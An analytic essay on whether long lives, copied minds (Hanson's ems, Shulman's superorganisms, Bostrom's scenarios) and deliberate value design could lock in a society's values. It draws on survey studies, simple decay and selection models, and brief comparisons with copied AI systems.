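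These estimates are far apart. An average rule of 16 years implies a risk of about 6% a year if the risk is constant, and a ruler facing that risk would have less than a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview. Caplan's 80% implies a risk of about a third of 1% a year. By 1953 Stalin had destroyed his rivals and was surely safer than the average dictator, but 80% still looks high, because it leaves only a one-in-five chance that any coup, assassination, revolt or lost war would have removed him in those 65 years.

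Sandberg's figure also has problems. He said it came from "a little statistical model" he had been playing with, and he didn't name the database or give a margin of error. More importantly, an average can hide rare cases. The average would rise by four years if every dictator ruled four years longer, but also if one in 300 ruled an extra 1,200 years and the rest gained nothing. The rare case is the one that matters for lock-in, and data on rulers who all aged can't exclude it.

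A dictator's death gives a regime an opening to change but does not reliably lead to it. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 38 years after Stalin died. When Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and Kim Jong-il in 2011, officials kept each death secret for more than a day (Carnegie Endowment, 2015), and power stayed in the family both times. Spain did become a democracy after Franco died, so the headline *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy* goes too far.

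Supporters of life extension sometimes answer fears of immortal dictators by listing tyrants who fell from power. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* names Mussolini, Ceausescu and others, and treats Stalin and Castro as exceptions. The list leaves out Mao and the first two Kims, who died in office. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The rise may be due to better medicine or to better methods of holding on to power. If the methods have improved, past data will understate how long a future dictator could rule.

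The copies in MacAskill's example would deal with what Sandberg considers the main danger, provided they were loyal. Their loyalty is doubtful, because every copy of Stalin in the Politburo would have his ambition and his suspicion of colleagues. Stalin might be safer with AI systems trained to obey him.

### Planck's remark about science

Death may matter more for ideas than for governments. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins less by persuading its opponents than by outliving them, while younger people grow up already used to it. People often shorten this to the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work in the same way, and may need new people who form their moral views without too much steering. (Parents or governments able to design the next generation's values could therefore stop it even if people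 went on dying.)

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper a researcher had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the economists used an algorithm to collect other papers on closely related topics, and treated each collection as a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields whose eminent researchers were still alive, matched by the original paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations, and by the researcher's age.

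After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the rise had made up for the fall. The rise was greatest, at about 38%, for non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations, and there was no increase in their least cited papers. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and from papers that did not build on the star's.

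The stars had rarely blocked these outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure. The effect was larger when the star was especially eminent. It also seemed smaller when the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled funding, which suggests that a school of thought can stay dominant after its founder dies.

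This supports only part of Planck's remark. Earlier studies had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. The newcomers in this study were not necessarily young, and they entered because one dominant person had gone, rather than a whole generation. Their total output did not rise, so their new papers at least partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Those papers also seldom overturned the subfield's accepted views.

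Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The deaths of older ones changed little, perhaps because they no longer dominated their subfields. If so, ageing already weakens a leader's influence before death ends it. That is worrying for a world without ageing, where a researcher who stayed at their peak for centuries would keep discouraging challengers. Moral thought may be different, since it has no grant panels and involves far more people.

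### How much adults change their minds

To find out about ordinary people, researchers ask the same adults the same questions several times. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans three times each, over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They wanted to separate lasting changes from temporary ones and from mistakes in answering. If people have settled views and merely waver around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. If people change and stay changed, the second should predict it better. The researchers therefore fitted

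third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where φ is 0.5 if all changes are temporary and moves towards 1 as more of them last. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α is a constant.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. If none had really changed their minds, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer in the third interview, and half should have gone back to the old one. 147 kept the new answer, about 18 more than expected. So less than 1% of the sample showed signs of a lasting change, even though φ was higher for this question than for three-quarters of the others.

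About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. On most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the figure was never above 5%. Where age made a consistent difference, adults aged 30 or under usually changed more. Gay rights was an exception to the general stability, as all six questions about it showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement, in which people born later replace people born earlier.

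If a moral change moved everyone in the same direction by the same amount, α would absorb the movement and φ would not reflect it, so the change would look like stability. Errors in answering also pull φ towards 0.5, and four years is a short time.

Longer studies find only slightly more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and found lasting change on 297 of 428 items, but on average people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers differ across the population.) *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) compared such changes with the differences between people that exist when a study begins. Across 609 items from seven panels in five countries, change during the study accounted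 for less than 10% of the systematic variation on average, and for almost none on many questions about abortion, civil liberties and trust.

Some of those initial differences may come from earlier adult experience, so the 10% does not measure how much people change over a whole life. Still, the studies all find that adults change slowly, and Edelmann and colleagues conclude that many changes in a society's culture probably come more from cohort replacement than from current events. This evidence makes it reasonable to worry about a society without deaths.

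### Replacement and persuasion in a simple model

Slow change within people can nevertheless matter a great deal once lives are long. Suppose that everyone alive today holds an old view, that every newcomer holds a new one, and that births exactly balance deaths. Each year a fraction 1/L of people die, where L is the mean lifespan, and a fraction c of those who hold the old view give it up for good. The share of the population still holding it after t years is

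S(t) = e^(−(1/L + c)t)

which falls to one half after

T = ln 2 / (1/L + c)

years. If nobody ever changes their mind, c is zero and T is 0.693 × L. Half the old views are gone after about 55 years when the mean lifespan is 80, and after about 693 when it is 1,000. If 1% of people also change their minds each year, the two figures drop to 31 and 63. Making lives even longer hardly matters after that, because T can never exceed ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 years.

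| Mean lifespan | Years to halve old views, no change of mind | With 0.5% changing per year | With 1% changing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| 200 years | 139 | 69 | 46 |
| 1,000 years | 693 | 116 | 63 |
| No deaths | never | 139 | 69 |

The model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age. This is wrong for people today (if everyone lived to exactly 80, half the population would be dead after 40 years), but it suits a world in which ageing has stopped and people die only from accidents and violence.

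The value of c is much more important, and 1% is probably too high for most opinions. Kiley and Vaisey's result of under 1% in two years implies less than 0.5% a year. At 0.5% and with no deaths, old views would take 139 years to halve, about two and a half times as long as replacement alone takes with present lifespans. Moral change would be considerably slower, but it would not stop. This also assumes that people mainly change their views in one direction. If people returned to the old view as often as others left it, its share in a population without deaths would fall towards one half but never below it.

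Lersch's average leads to a similar conclusion. A person moving 0.07 standard deviations per decade would need about 140 years to move one standard deviation, which is longer than anyone lives but a small part of a thousand-year life. Nobody knows whether the drift would continue in one direction for so long.

Among digital people, c would depend partly on who controlled the computers. Frequently resetting people to an earlier state could push c close to zero, and T would then have no upper limit. Ending death alone therefore does much less to fix values than ending death and also preventing people from changing their minds.

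### Life extension and stagnation

Even if death helps societies change, it is a terrible way to bring change about. Sandberg estimates that age-related conditions kill 100,000 people a day, or more than 36 million a year, and each death destroys skills and experience that took decades to build. Generational turnover doesn't guarantee improvement either, because it removes reformers along with their opponents, and a new generation can have worse values than the last. The practical question is whether societies could stay open to change by other means.

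Sandberg worries more about universities than about dictatorships, because a professor who never aged could keep getting better at academic intrigue and hold on to a post forever. He proposes term limits, perhaps a rule that nobody may do the same job for more than a century. This would free up positions, and democracies already limit the terms of many leaders. But the stars in Azoulay and colleagues' study discouraged challengers mostly without holding any office that a term limit could take away. Someone would also have to enforce the limits, and a dictator would not.

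Markets may depend less on death to make room for change. Fight Aging!'s *Immortality Will End in Communism* (2009) quotes Caplan's reply to the fear that the young would wait for ever behind the old. Talented young people can move to an employer who pays them what they are worth or start their own firms, and old firms can fail without anybody dying. Caplan fears immortal dictators but not immortal managers, which is consistent because firms have competitors and a totalitarian state tries to prevent competition. Moral norms fall somewhere in between, since people can found a new community with its own values but cannot so easily escape laws that a long-lived majority keeps voting for.

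New births could also dilute old views. If nobody died and the population grew by 1% a year, the share of people who were alive at the start would halve in about 69 years. The share of people holding an old view would halve in about the same time if 1% of them changed their minds each year. However, after a thousand years of such growth, the population would be about 22,000 times as large. Karnofsky's point about limited room applies here, and newcomers would stop arriving once growth stopped. The people who were there first might also keep most of the wealth and power, however small their share of the population became.

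Sandberg suggests comparing societies of different average ages to see whether older ones are more rigid. He sees little sign that they are, and mentions northern Europe, where people live long and do not seem especially resistant to change. This is weak evidence, because old people in northern Europe still die, and the region also differs from younger societies in wealth and education.

A further reply is that treatments able to stop ageing would also keep brains young, and so keep people open to new ideas. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research that found predictable shifts in values over a lifetime, and several of the opinions that Kiley and Vaisey studied stopped changing after about 30. But these patterns could come from brain ageing or from experiences that come with age, such as settling into a career and a circle of friends. Rejuvenation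 would help only if the cause is brain ageing. Edelmann and colleagues found that American graduates changed less than people without degrees on more than 80% of the items they compared. Differences in age or background may explain part of this, but if education itself settles people's opinions, a 300-year-old with a young brain could still have very fixed opinions.

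## Which minds would be copied most

A society's values can change even if nobody changes their mind, because some kinds of people leave more descendants than others. Among humans this takes a very long time. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build computers for them, and each copy would start life as a trained adult with its original's values. Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that such copying would make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again, and that a few dozen people might supply most of the world's workers.

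### How one lawyer could fill a profession

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay to have her copied. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start without them. She might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which for her means earning enough for some minimum standard of living. She need not give the copy any money. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

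The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that. Each new lawyer pushes wages down a little, so the copying continues until wages reach the lowest income she would accept. Even if many uploads refused to think about their lives this way, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages that low, provided they couldn't conspire to keep them up.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and Anna is willing to make copies of herself for wages as low as $20,000 and Ben for wages as low as $12,000 (the figures are invented). As both make copies, the wage falls to $20,000 and Anna stops. Ben continues until it reaches $12,000, and by then most contract lawyers are copies of him. Skill also matters, because Hanson counts wages per piece of work, not per hour. If Anna could do twice as much work in a year as Ben, she could charge less per contract than he does and still earn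 her minimum, so most contract lawyers would be copies of her instead.

An upload could also change trades. If plumbers earned more than an upload's minimum, even after the cost of training, copies could borrow money to learn plumbing.

The uploads who multiply would therefore be capable people willing to work for little who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up. To get their money back, they would look for skilled people with the most extreme and pliable values. They could also test drugs or even torture on copies, starting each experiment from an identical mind. Hanson does not recommend such experiments and suspects that ordinary people vary enough to make them unnecessary.

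He expects selection in the long run to favour whatever gives a line of copies the best return on its investments, rather than copying as often as possible. That could include some leisure, if it keeps the workers productive. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having them would be numerous for a while, then run short of money. Selection should also favour a relaxed attitude to death. An upload with a recent backup might send a copy on a venture that would probably fail, and regard losing that copy as no worse than forgetting what happened at a drunken party.

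According to Hanson, children would be a poor investment because copied adults could offer new perspectives more cheaply. If he is right, the population could grow very quickly without adding many young people, who seem to have brought about much of the moral change in the past.

### Advantages of the first people uploaded

Hanson thought the first uploads might gain a lasting lead in two situations. In one, copying an existing upload is far cheaper than scanning another brain. In the other, computers are already so cheap that the first uploads run very fast and gain years of experience before rivals arrive. Employers would also know what these uploads could do. In that case, Hanson thought, "the first few dozen uploads" might be copied billions of times and do nearly every kind of job.

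Those few dozen might not be the best people for the work. Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people who had paid to have their bodies or brains frozen after death, because it might be easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains. The character of most future workers would then depend partly on who had signed up for cryonics decades earlier. This would be an example of persistent path-dependence, since other people could easily have been uploaded first.

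Hanson concluded that delaying uploading would make the outcome more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first uploads could then multiply faster. This holds only if the cost of scanning falls more slowly than the cost of copying. If a delay also made scanning cheap, thousands of people could upload at about the same time and nobody would have much of a head start.

Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), gives another reason why an early lead might not last. He expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to come from people at the peak of their careers, while later scans come from younger people who are better at learning. He also expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, so an early upload could not keep improving forever. An employer could restart it from an old backup, but the restarted copy would have to relearn any skills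 gained since the backup was made.

### A thousand clans

*The Age of Em* describes a society of "ems", Hanson's word for brain emulations. All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects that by the time about a thousand people have been scanned for their ability to work, wages will have fallen to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans. Everyone would know their members by a single name, such as "John", and these clans would discriminate against rarer clans.

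In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson gave a lower number, saying that most ems will descend from "a few hundred humans". He added that he was already too old to have a chance of founding a successful clan.

If we treat everyone alive today as a separate type, the effective number of types is about eight billion. A thousand clans of equal size would reduce it to 1,000. If ten of those clans made up half the population, it would be about 40. These figures count originals, so they don't measure how far copies might grow apart.

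Hanson also expects that the clans, because ems are poor, would value hard work, religion and hierarchy more than people in rich countries do now, and leisure and variety less. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld argues that selection will favor ems who want many copies of themselves and ems who don't mind making copies that live only briefly. The second group might come to care more about the survival of clans than of individuals, much as some people now care more about a species than about each animal in it. Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, and thinks such arguments should shift our probabilities by single percentage points at most.

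Caplan accepted that only a few people would be copied but disagreed about which ones. Reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In another Econlib post (2016), he described how an owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death to find out how much they could do, and then punish any other copy that did less. He expected owners to breed ems for docility, like farm animals.

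Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and that threats of pain do not motivate them. Pain seems to work only for routine physical labour. Caplan later estimated that 80% of the claims he had checked were wrong. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that about half of their disagreements came from this one assumption, and asked for examples of unusually productive robot-like workers.

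Hanson has the better evidence about today's workers, but nobody has ever been able to search millions of people for someone both brilliant and docile and then copy that person. A few such people may exist, and copying would make a few enough to fill the workforce. The two economists' predictions are equally bad for the variety of minds, but they imply very different values, since a world of driven champions would probably be much harder to rule than a world of willing servants.

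### How fast one type can take over

Biologists have a simple formula for how quickly a type spreads when it reproduces slightly faster than its rivals. If a type makes up a share p of the population, its odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose that in each round of copying, every member of the type leaves 1 + s times as many copies as a member of any other type. The odds are then multiplied by 1 + s in each round, so after t rounds

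pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = (1 + s)ᵗ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

A type that starts at 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. If its advantage is s per round, it reaches even odds, or half the population, after ln 99 / ln(1 + s) rounds. With an advantage of 5%, that is about 94 rounds. At 25 years per human generation, this would take well over 2,000 years, and many things could remove the advantage in that time. With one round of copying a month, it would take about eight years.

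| Advantage per round | Rounds to grow from 1% to half | At 25 years per round | At one month per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 11,500 years | 38 years |
| 5% | 94 | 2,400 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 25 | 630 years | 2 years |
| 100% | 7 | 170 years | 7 months |

Starting out rare is only a modest handicap. With the same 5% advantage, copies of one person among eight billion would make up half the population after 467 monthly rounds, or about 39 years. A type takes as long to grow from half the population to 99% as it does to grow from 1% to half.

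Selection among ems does not need economic growth. Even if the number of computers stayed the same, their owners could replace one worker with another, and a slightly better worker would spread as they did so. Selection could therefore happen even if growth were much slower than Hanson predicts, and Caplan may well be right that it would be. He thinks Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, is fantasy. He points to hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

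The formula assumes that copies keep their type. If a fraction m of them change type each round, a rare type spreads only if (1 + s)(1 − m) is greater than 1. For an advantage s of 5%, m must be below about 4.8%. Fewer than 0.5% of American adults make a lasting change of mind on a typical survey question in a year. But the typical em in the introduction to *The Age of Em* runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would live through about 83 years in a month. At 0.5% a year, about a third of the copies would have changed their minds on a given question by then. Selection for particular opinions would therefore be weak unless employers kept making new copies from a stored original, which they would have good commercial reasons to do.

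### Bostrom's two scenarios

Hanson's ems still think and feel much like people. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described two scenarios in which competition goes further.

He called one of them "The Mindless Outsourcers". In this scenario, researchers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, such as its skill at arithmetic or language, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work better together, so they earn more and spread. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better module, then rent another to put its thoughts into words, and finally let an "executive" module run its life. Uploads that insist on doing these tasks themselves gradually lose out. The resulting economy could be rich and extremely complex, yet contain nobody who is conscious.

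In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious, but those who spend time on jokes, friendship, music or sport lose out to those who do only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom argues that people like these activities because such tastes helped our ancestors survive and have children. The same tastes may not be an advantage in an economy of copied minds.

Bostrom described both outcomes to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to go well, not to predict them, and he gave some reasons why they might not happen. A language module might have to develop alongside a particular arithmetic module to work with it, in which case whole minds of roughly human size would remain the most efficient. Art and humour might also survive as ways of showing off. He was sceptical about this, because much display in nature, such as the peacock's tail, exists to attract mates, and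 uploads would reproduce without them. Employers could also have an auditor inspect a mind directly instead of relying on display, just as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging an applicant's wealth by their watch.

Hanson's forecast is milder than either scenario. He thinks minds are too complicated for anyone to remove a major human capacity without damaging the rest, but he expects some inclinations to weaken, such as those for art, sex and parenting. How far competition could change minds therefore depends on how well engineers understand them. The outsourcing scenario would require a very good understanding, but the scenario of constant work could come about just by choosing which people to copy.

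Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which people who enjoy life could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. Suppose eight billion such people keep everything they own while an equally large population of tireless workers doubles every month. After one year, the original eight billion would be 0.02% of the total. Every way of life would still exist, but if the workers were all alike, the effective number of types would be barely above one. Bostrom regards even this second outcome as a disaster, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the minority could keep its property for ever.

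Accurate copying would not prevent either outcome. It stops random errors, but Bostrom notes that new types can also arise when minds learn, mature or recombine their modules. Some people alive today would probably choose to outsource their minds or give up leisure if it helped them multiply. An institution might preserve its founders' values perfectly and still lose ground to someone else's equally accurate copies. Bostrom proposes changing which types succeed, which he thinks only a singleton could do reliably.

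### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman thought that groups might win such competition. His paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could get far more work out of each computer. People's productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism would save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best and delete the others. Its members would consent to this treatment, while ordinary uploads would try to escape.

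They would also agree to be deleted before their values had time to diverge, so every copy would keep the same tested loyalties for as long as it ran. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes much the same practice for an institution that wants to preserve its values. In Shulman's argument, however, firms would adopt the practice because it is profitable, and stable values would be a by-product.

Some people might agree to be deleted and replaced by a copy made earlier, because they believe they would survive as the copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. He admits that this case is easier to accept than replacement by an earlier copy, because the person who steps out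 of the machine remembers everything up to the journey. Other people might consent for the sake of a cause, as soldiers do. Employers would need only a few suitable originals, and training could strengthen their commitment.

Once wages barely covered the cost of computing, even a modest gain in productivity would let one group outbid the others for hardware. Countries that banned superorganisms might fall behind countries that allowed them. Shulman gives a military example in which a first strike would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would have strong reason not to attack, but a superorganism could replace its losses from backups and might accept those losses.

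Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias, that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman assumes. He points out that a team or firm usually shares values more closely than a nation, and that the values in one brain are more unified than those of a family or species. A group that always goes back to one saved mind also loses what its copies have learned in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge the copies. The mind that is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist in that task.

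He also thinks that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains. An em could agree before being copied that the copy will have certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay its way. The em would have to be willing to accept such terms, but this is probably a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. Hanson accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensely trained em, but he sees no reason why this should lead to a single worldwide group.

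This is a good answer to the idea that superorganisms would keep growing until only one was left. It gives less reason to expect diversity to survive, because Hanson himself expects most ems at any moment to be short-lived copies from about a thousand clans. Nearly everyone would descend from a tiny number of people whether the clans have different values and trade with each other, as Hanson expects, or merge into a few disciplined blocs, as Shulman thinks they might.

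### Are copies good enough substitutes?

The argument about the lawyer works best if a thousand copies of her are as useful as a thousand different lawyers. Hanson admitted in 1994 that a large family of copies might be at a disadvantage in creative trades because its members think alike, but he thought standardised workers would have an advantage in trades like contract law, where a reputation helps.

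This concession could change the result considerably, because the selection formula assumes that a type keeps the same advantage as it becomes more common. Suppose instead that a type has a 5% advantage when rare and loses one percentage point of it for every ten points of population share it gains. It would stop growing at half the population, where its advantage reaches zero. If every type's advantage ran out at a 1% share, at least a hundred types would survive. The number of surviving types would then depend on how much customers will pay for variety.

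*The Age of Em* allows for this to some extent. Hanson expects successful teams to combine members with different thinking styles, and he briefly discusses a world with many more viable clans. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, reports that Hanson thinks the people scanned would supply all the variation the economy needs. That may be true, but an economy may need much less variety than a society needs to notice its moral mistakes, because customers don't pay for dissenting views about how ems should be treated.

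Copies might also make themselves different from one another. Hanson suggests that an upload in a family of a million would try harder to stand out, including in its values. He compares this to identical twins, who he says are much less alike when they live together than when they grow up apart, though he gives no source. Even twins who grow up together are usually far more alike than strangers.

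It is unclear how far variety among one person's copies could replace the variety between people. Copies could divide up the possibilities, with one joining a monastery because another had already gone into politics. A person who would never risk a religious conversion might let one copy in a million try it. But some outlooks come from experiences that nobody chooses, such as the death of a child, and people often change their views because they meet intelligent people who disagree with them. Someone who mostly meets copies of themselves will have fewer such encounters. Nobody can yet measure how many more states of mind humanity as a whole could reach than one person's copies. Guesses could range from less than twice as many to over a hundred times as many.

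The argument also assumes that governments allow copying. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes objected that most people would find Hanson's scenario frightening and would not trust promises that it would make them better off. He proposed taxing the wealthy, guaranteeing everyone an income and slowing the transition. Hanson replied that these measures would not stop selection. He said that stopping it would require strict limits on how many copies each upload could make, as well as total population controls harsher than China's. Voters might demand such limits, but a single country that refused to impose them could become a home for copied workers.

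### If the copied workers are AI systems

Hanson's scenario assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, and he called the opening part of his 1994 argument "If A.I. Is Hard". In his TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he said that AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. His book *The Age of Em* assumes that AI is less than halfway to human ability when uploads appear. A 2016 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor listed the difficulty of understanding intelligence among its most uncertain assumptions. That assumption now looks wrong, because AI is already far ahead of brain emulation.

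Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as giving his exact scenario a chance of "much less than one in a thousand", though he hoped his analysis would still be useful in at least 10% of futures. Sandberg thinks the basic economics is the same for ems and AI. Once a machine can do a worker's job, anyone with money can add labour by buying more machines, and wages for that work fall towards the cost of running them.

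The prediction of few types also holds up, but for a different reason. Hanson noted that uploads might resemble commercial software, which costs a lot to develop and little to copy. This describes AI very well, since only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and each can then run huge numbers of copies. Suppose five developers supplied all the AI workers, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. If each developer's models counted as one type, the effective number of types would be 2.4, far below Hanson's thousand clans. Counting every customised version as a separate type would give a much higher figure, so the right count depends on whether customisation changes a model's values or only its manner.

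The lawyer's minimum income doesn't matter for AI, because a company can copy an AI whether or not it finds its life worth living. Nobody needs to search for people who are happy to live on little. Developers choose a model's values, as far as their methods allow, and customers decide which models spread. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan thought that humans would at first control which brains they copied and in what circumstances. This fairly describes how companies deploy AI now, so his prediction of docile workers may fit AI better than it fits ems. A developer can try to train a capable model to be obedient instead of having to find an obedient genius.

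Hanson told Horgan that ems (emulated human brains) would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, because they would inherit those desires from the people whose brains were copied. AI systems get their values from training, which doesn't confine them to that range. If training went wrong, the AI systems in a world of copies could all share values that no human has ever held.

Superorganisms are also easier to explain. A chatbot typically begins each conversation from the same stored weights, and nobody asks for its consent when the conversation ends. Developers therefore already have something like the supply of fresh, identical workers that Shulman thought would require unusually selfless people. They can also train the next model on the combined records of what many copies did. This weakens Hanson's point about lost learning, which relied on his doubt that anyone could merge ems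 who had adapted to different jobs.

The early lead looks much less secure for an AI model than for an upload. Developers replace their models often, and customers can switch to a rival's model without waiting for anyone to grow up or retrain. A model might do half the world's office work one year and none three years later, in which case its values would have been widespread but not locked in. A lasting lead would have to belong to the developer, which might have more computers, data and money than any rival and could train each new model to keep the old one's values. Values could also outlast a developer if rivals trained their models on its models' answers, since political leanings can spread this way.

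## Choosing the values of successors and of one's future self

Competition among copied minds would favour whichever values gave them an advantage, without anybody choosing those values. People may also learn to choose values deliberately, for their children, for the AI systems they build and for themselves. Parents and teachers have always tried to do this, with mixed results. If someone found reliable methods, new generations might no longer change a society's morals much.

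### Lewis's master generation

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Whoever owns the aeroplanes can refuse to carry you, and contraception gives the living power over people who do not exist yet. Each generation shapes the next but also rebels against the one before, so none has had complete control. Lewis imagined a generation that could use selective breeding and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Later generations would be weaker, even if they had wonderful machines, because that generation would already have decided how they would use them. A few hundred planners could rule billions of people, most of them born after the planners had died.

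Lewis saw two differences between these planners and ordinary teachers. First, the planners would succeed where earlier educators had failed. The philosopher John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, and Lewis was thankful that real mothers and children had been too stubborn to go along with such schemes. Second, teachers used to pass on a morality they believed also applied to themselves, while the planners would treat morality as a product. Lewis thought this would leave them no standard for deciding which morality to make. That seems too strong, because people who can manufacture values will still have some of their own. They may simply pass those on, which would be enough to make those values last.

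Their control would not have to be perfect. Suppose that a share r of those whose parents held a value keep it, and that nobody else picks it up. If everyone held the value at the start, a share rᵍ of the population still holds it after g generations, and that share halves every ln 2 / ln(1/r) generations. With 25 years to a generation:

| Share who keep their parents' value | Generations until half have lost it | Years |
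|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 78 |
| 95% | 14 | 340 |
| 99% | 69 | 1,700 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 17,000 |

However, the second generation would inherit the tools as well as the values, and could use those tools to make its own children different. The first generation would stay in control only if it also made its successors want to keep the design unchanged.

### How design differs from upbringing

Children don't consent to their upbringing either. Parents choose a child's school and religion, sometimes against the child's wishes, and *Existentialism and My ‘Postwolf’ Dachshund* argues that holding genetic choices to a higher standard is inconsistent. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, also argues that objections like Lewis's fail, though he tries to explain why so many people find them convincing.

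The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature*, tried to answer the comparison between upbringing and altering an embryo's genes to give a child certain talents or traits. In his view, upbringing works through communication. Parents have reasons for their demands, and although a small child may not understand them, a teenager can dispute them and an adult can later reject them. The child cannot dispute a genetic change in this way. She can interpret what her parents intended but cannot revise it, and she can never design them in turn. Habermas thought this would damage the relations between free and equal people. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since almost anyone would consent to that.

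Habermas was worried about the girl who wants a different life and learns that her parents chose her genes in the hope that she would be a musician. He saw no loss of freedom if she came to share that hope. He did not claim that genes determine a person's life.

Critics doubt that upbringing is as open to discussion as Habermas supposed. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* points out that upbringing begins at birth, when an infant understands nothing. Its example is a very young child whose parents put her through intensive tennis training that leaves her unable to do much else. According to the review, Habermas accepted that if genetic choices are wrong because they close off a child's future, such training is wrong too.

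Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, suggests that parents could choose only traits that help in almost any life, such as a good memory. Habermas had already objected that being unable to forget can be a curse. Pugh answers that parents can't be certain bedtime stories will do good either, yet nobody objects to them. He also quotes Bostrom's point that our descendants will presumably have better technology and could undo our designs, but concedes that a child might have to live with an unwanted trait for years before anyone accepted her consent to remove it.

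Bostrom's point is more reassuring about talents than about values. A woman who resents her musical ear will want to get rid of it, but one whose parents gave her a deep respect for authority may see nothing to undo, even if the technology is cheap. Reversibility therefore depends on whether the design leaves people able to object to it. Ordinary upbringing usually leaves children able to object, partly because it is imprecise and partly because they also learn from friends, books and other adults.

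Diversity also depends on how many people choose the values. If millions of parents each had complete control over one child's values, the next generation would still disagree about much, unless the parents all wanted the same thing. A single ministry with complete control over every child's values could end that disagreement. Precise control can therefore make each family's values last without making society uniform.

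Choosing the values of biological children remains speculative. Nobody knows how to edit an embryo's DNA to produce a particular moral conviction, and genes seem to influence attitudes only through many small effects. But AI developers already choose values for the systems they train, and there are few of these developers.

### Subjects who approve of their rulers

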